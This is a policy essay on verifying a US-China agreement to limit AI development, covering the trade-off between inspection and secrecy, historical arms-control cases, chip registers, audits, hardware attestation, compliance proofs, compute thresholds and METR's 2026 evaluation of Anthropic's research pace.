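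The model assumes that A never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since B might be punished even if it complied.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to what inspections could have revealed about Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but they would also have seen how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials mostly took the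 obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström thought Saddam wanted his enemies to stay unsure whether he was armed. Coe and Vaynman reply that Koblentz found no evidence for that motive and a good deal against it, including recordings in which senior Iraqi officials discuss inspections as a threat to the regime. If Coe and Vaynman are right, more inspection on the same terms would not have prevented the 2003 war, though different inspectors might have.

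Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through the years it took to build. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told whether they had. Inspection was technically feasible, since Allied supervisors had monitored Germany successfully after 1919. But Britain's Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had to worry that if inspections revealed these shortages, France might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany.

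During the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that the other side could count from space. The INF Treaty was the main exception. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The treaty, signed in 1987, limited permanent inspection to one factory on each side, and American engineers designed a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

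These cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off is a common obstacle. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how much was at stake but doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also chose the cases, and each one had other reasons for failure.

### Where AI data centres fit

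Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely a technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy. When a technology is widely integrated, inspectors who examine it will also see many other parts of the armed forces and the economy.

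They sorted 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, into 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. 2 cases, few obstacles | Warships, tanks, artillery. 16 cases, with agreements that restrict inspection or do without it |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology. 6 cases, some with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970. 5 cases, almost no agreements |

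Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and did not stop the Soviet programme. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs of military use would be in a system's code, which states would be unwilling to show. They suggest governing what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that this means responding only after the damage is done.

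That forecast concerns AI systems, and data centres are harder to classify. Outsiders can find a large AI data centre but cannot see what its chips are doing, or whether they are working for a bank or an air force. Integration is also high, because one site may serve thousands of firms. So a limit on the size or number of sites belongs with limits on warships, which states have achieved, while a limit on what the chips compute belongs in the dead zone.

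States can partly choose how easily a technology can be checked and how much checking exposes. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites for the success of SALT I after a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in how the missiles were based also mattered. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets used the same launch pads, but by 1971 the military ones stood in silos that were clearly different from space launch sites. Operators could likewise put large AI training runs in buildings used for nothing else, so that inspectors would see less unrelated work.

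A broader limit would also make checking easier. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that if the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, inspectors would not have had to tell a lorry from an army truck. The cost to the economy would have been absurd. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose something closer to this for AI, accepting a real economic loss in exchange for a limit that outsiders could verify. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of all AI training, whatever its purpose, and check the limit by tracking chips. Existing safe applications would remain available.

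### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

An inspector cannot confirm a goal like "slow down." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims, then discusses three complementary ways to check those claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It notes that the methods vary in maturity. The table covers the four most discussed methods, and its judgments of readiness are rough.

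| Method | Claim it checks | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and declared sites | This state has these chips in these places | Total hardware and its locations | Most parts exist, but rivals have no shared register |
| Audited reports of compute use | This share of the chips did this kind of work | Research priorities, customers, the size of coming models | Companies have begun to admit auditors voluntarily |
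| Chips that attest to their workload | This chip ran this approved software | Little, but both sides must trust the chip's maker | In commercial use for data security, untested for treaties |
| Proofs of compliance | This model took less compute than the limit | Almost nothing beyond the claim | Research stage for leading models |

A chip register resembles the data exchange under New START. Manufacturers record the serial number of every advanced chip they sell, and owners declare where each one is and report when it moves. Inspectors then visit a declared site, pick serial numbers at random and look for the chips. The formula for checking missiles also applies here. If 1% of the entries are false, a random check of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, almost regardless of the site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* could already trace more than three-quarters of all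 AI chips to their owners from the makers' records. The register does not cover sites that a state has not declared.

It also reveals nothing about how anyone trains a model, but it does disclose a list of addresses, which would be useful to a government planning sabotage. Many of the largest sites are already known from satellite images, so the added exposure is probably modest for the United States. China's sites are less well known, so Beijing would be giving up more.

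Auditors work on site, starting from company logs of the kind Dean and Larsen proposed. They compare the logs with electricity meters and bills, examine a sample of jobs in detail and interview staff. They then publish only the share of compute that went to each kind of work. To do this, the auditors have to see what the company is trying to build, so an audit exposes more than any other method here.

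Hardware attestation lets an auditor rely on signed records from chips for some of what would otherwise be a matter of judgment. The maker puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts a job, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with the key. A remote auditor checks the signature against the maker's public records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If one of those programs counts operations and records how many chips are working together, the signed record can support a claim about the size of a training run. The auditor sees fingerprints and totals but no code or data.

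Nvidia's H100 can already produce signed reports of this type. Nvidia built the feature for customers who want to know that nobody has tampered with a rented machine, which is an easier problem than persuading a rival state. The reports are only as trustworthy as the company that signs them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. US officials would have similar doubts about a report signed by Huawei.

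Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to prove a statement without revealing why it is true. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green one and doubts that they differ. The inspector hides them, swaps them or not at random, then shows them to a second person and asks whether they changed places. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone guessing would get ten answers in a row right about once in a thousand tries. After enough correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the balls differ but hasn't learned which is red.

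For a training run, the developer would first seal its records by publishing a fingerprint of them that it cannot alter later. It would then produce a mathematical proof that the sealed records lead to the finished model and that the operations add up to less than the limit. Such proofs take vastly more computing than the work they describe, and published examples cover small models. A method that needs less computing is to rerun random stretches of the training on a machine that both sides trust and that outputs only whether the results match. If 5% of the stretches are false, 60 reruns have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. In a run divided into 10,000 stretches, that would use 0.6% of the original compute. Building a machine that both Washington and Beijing trust may be harder than doing the reruns.

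Leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Their request suggests that the tools were not ready.

### What cheaper training does to compute thresholds

Several of these methods check how many operations a training run used. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations makes that count less useful. The table extends the earlier estimate for a hidden site to smaller runs, again assuming H100 chips running at a third of full speed for about six months.

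| Size of the run | H100 chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1.3 MW |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.13 MW |

A threshold also goes out of date. If methods improve sixfold a year, a limit that stops a certain capability at 10^26 operations today would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The limit would then cover computers of a size that many universities own, so inspectors would have to enter far more buildings and see far more ordinary business. In the model, E rises while the detection needed stays the same, so the upper end of the range of workable inspection falls.

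In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN, one commenter concluded that a negotiated pause could not last as long as its proponents had assumed. Another, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed because the strongest models may have used more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. On this view, the important question is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the AI companies knows.

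Nesov's point gives thresholds on single training runs perhaps another year or two of usefulness at the current pace of improvement, but they are a poor foundation for a treaty meant to last a decade. A limit on a state's total stock of chips is a better one, because hardware still restricts what a state can do with better methods, and inspectors only have to count the chips.

### METR inside Anthropic

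The most thorough inspection of an AI developer so far took place at the developer's invitation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

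Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the arrangement as "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

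METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. The interval is wide for an inspection with this much access, and an outside analyst would probably get a wider one.

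Still, METR learned something from unreleased models that outsiders could not have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that hard to defend. A rival that tested only the models Anthropic sold would have had the wrong growth rate.

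Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research pace also differed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible, but a government trying to judge a rival's pace would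 have wanted the private estimate.

The redactions mentioned earlier covered most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it, and published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, but readers have to take its word for the rest. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. An audited report of compute use would have to establish that division.

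Coe and Vaynman suggest that one way out of the trade-off is a third-party monitor that sees everything and reveals only whether the state complies. METR came quite close to this, and as far as anyone knows no competitor learned Anthropic's methods from it. But both sides must trust the monitor, and trust was strained even in METR's case. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Beijing would have larger doubts about an American non-profit whose host can delete its evidence, and Iraq's experience with inspectors would not reassure it.

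### Can better monitoring shrink the room for agreement?

Daley argued in August 2026 that better detection can undermine an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model shows one way this could happen. In the starting case of the earlier table, a detection rate of 70% improves A's prospects in a conflict by 8, which is less than the 10 it would give up by breaking the deal. At 90% the improvement is 12, so A does better by attacking. B can foresee this, and the agreement that was workable at 70% collapses. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that moderately faster detection can undo an early stop, even without any leak of secrets.

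In the same model, however, states choose how much monitoring to accept and never need full monitoring, so they can stop at 70%. They can also improve detection without letting inspectors see more, as the sensor for the INF Treaty did. Where a conflict would be very damaging, as between nuclear powers, the inspecting side has far more to lose by breaking the deal, which raises the upper limit on monitoring.

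The worry still applies to AI. An inspector who learns how a developer trains its models can take that knowledge home and build a better model, without attacking anyone or openly breaking the agreement. The cost of war can deter a government from using what its inspectors learn about where to aim at a missile base, but it does not deter this. Daley's argument is therefore a strong objection to audits that rival governments conduct themselves and a weak one to chip counts. It is also a good reason to fund proofs and attestation before any treaty requires them.

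### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China had no agreed limit on AI to verify. Their May 2026 summit in Beijing produced a new dialogue on AI, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted at the time that Beijing had announced it as a formal result and Washington had issued no matching statement. Before the two presidents met again in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to follow the dialogue with a joint statement on AI. After that meeting, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

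Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither phrase is a claim an inspector could check.

There was more movement outside government. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that the heads of leading AI laboratories in both countries had begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, and urged both governments to move quickly. Shih and eleven Chinese and Western co-authors, including Jeffrey Ding, whose work on how technologies spread was discussed earlier, published their paper on verification on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. The paper commits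 neither government to anything. Shih and colleagues write that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry, and they want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had proposed a smaller start in July. The two governments could share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control, and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings between experts. Sharing a test reveals little about the models it is meant for, so sharing tests probably already falls within the workable range. A chip register would be the natural next step, and the first to require either side to reveal something it now keeps secret.
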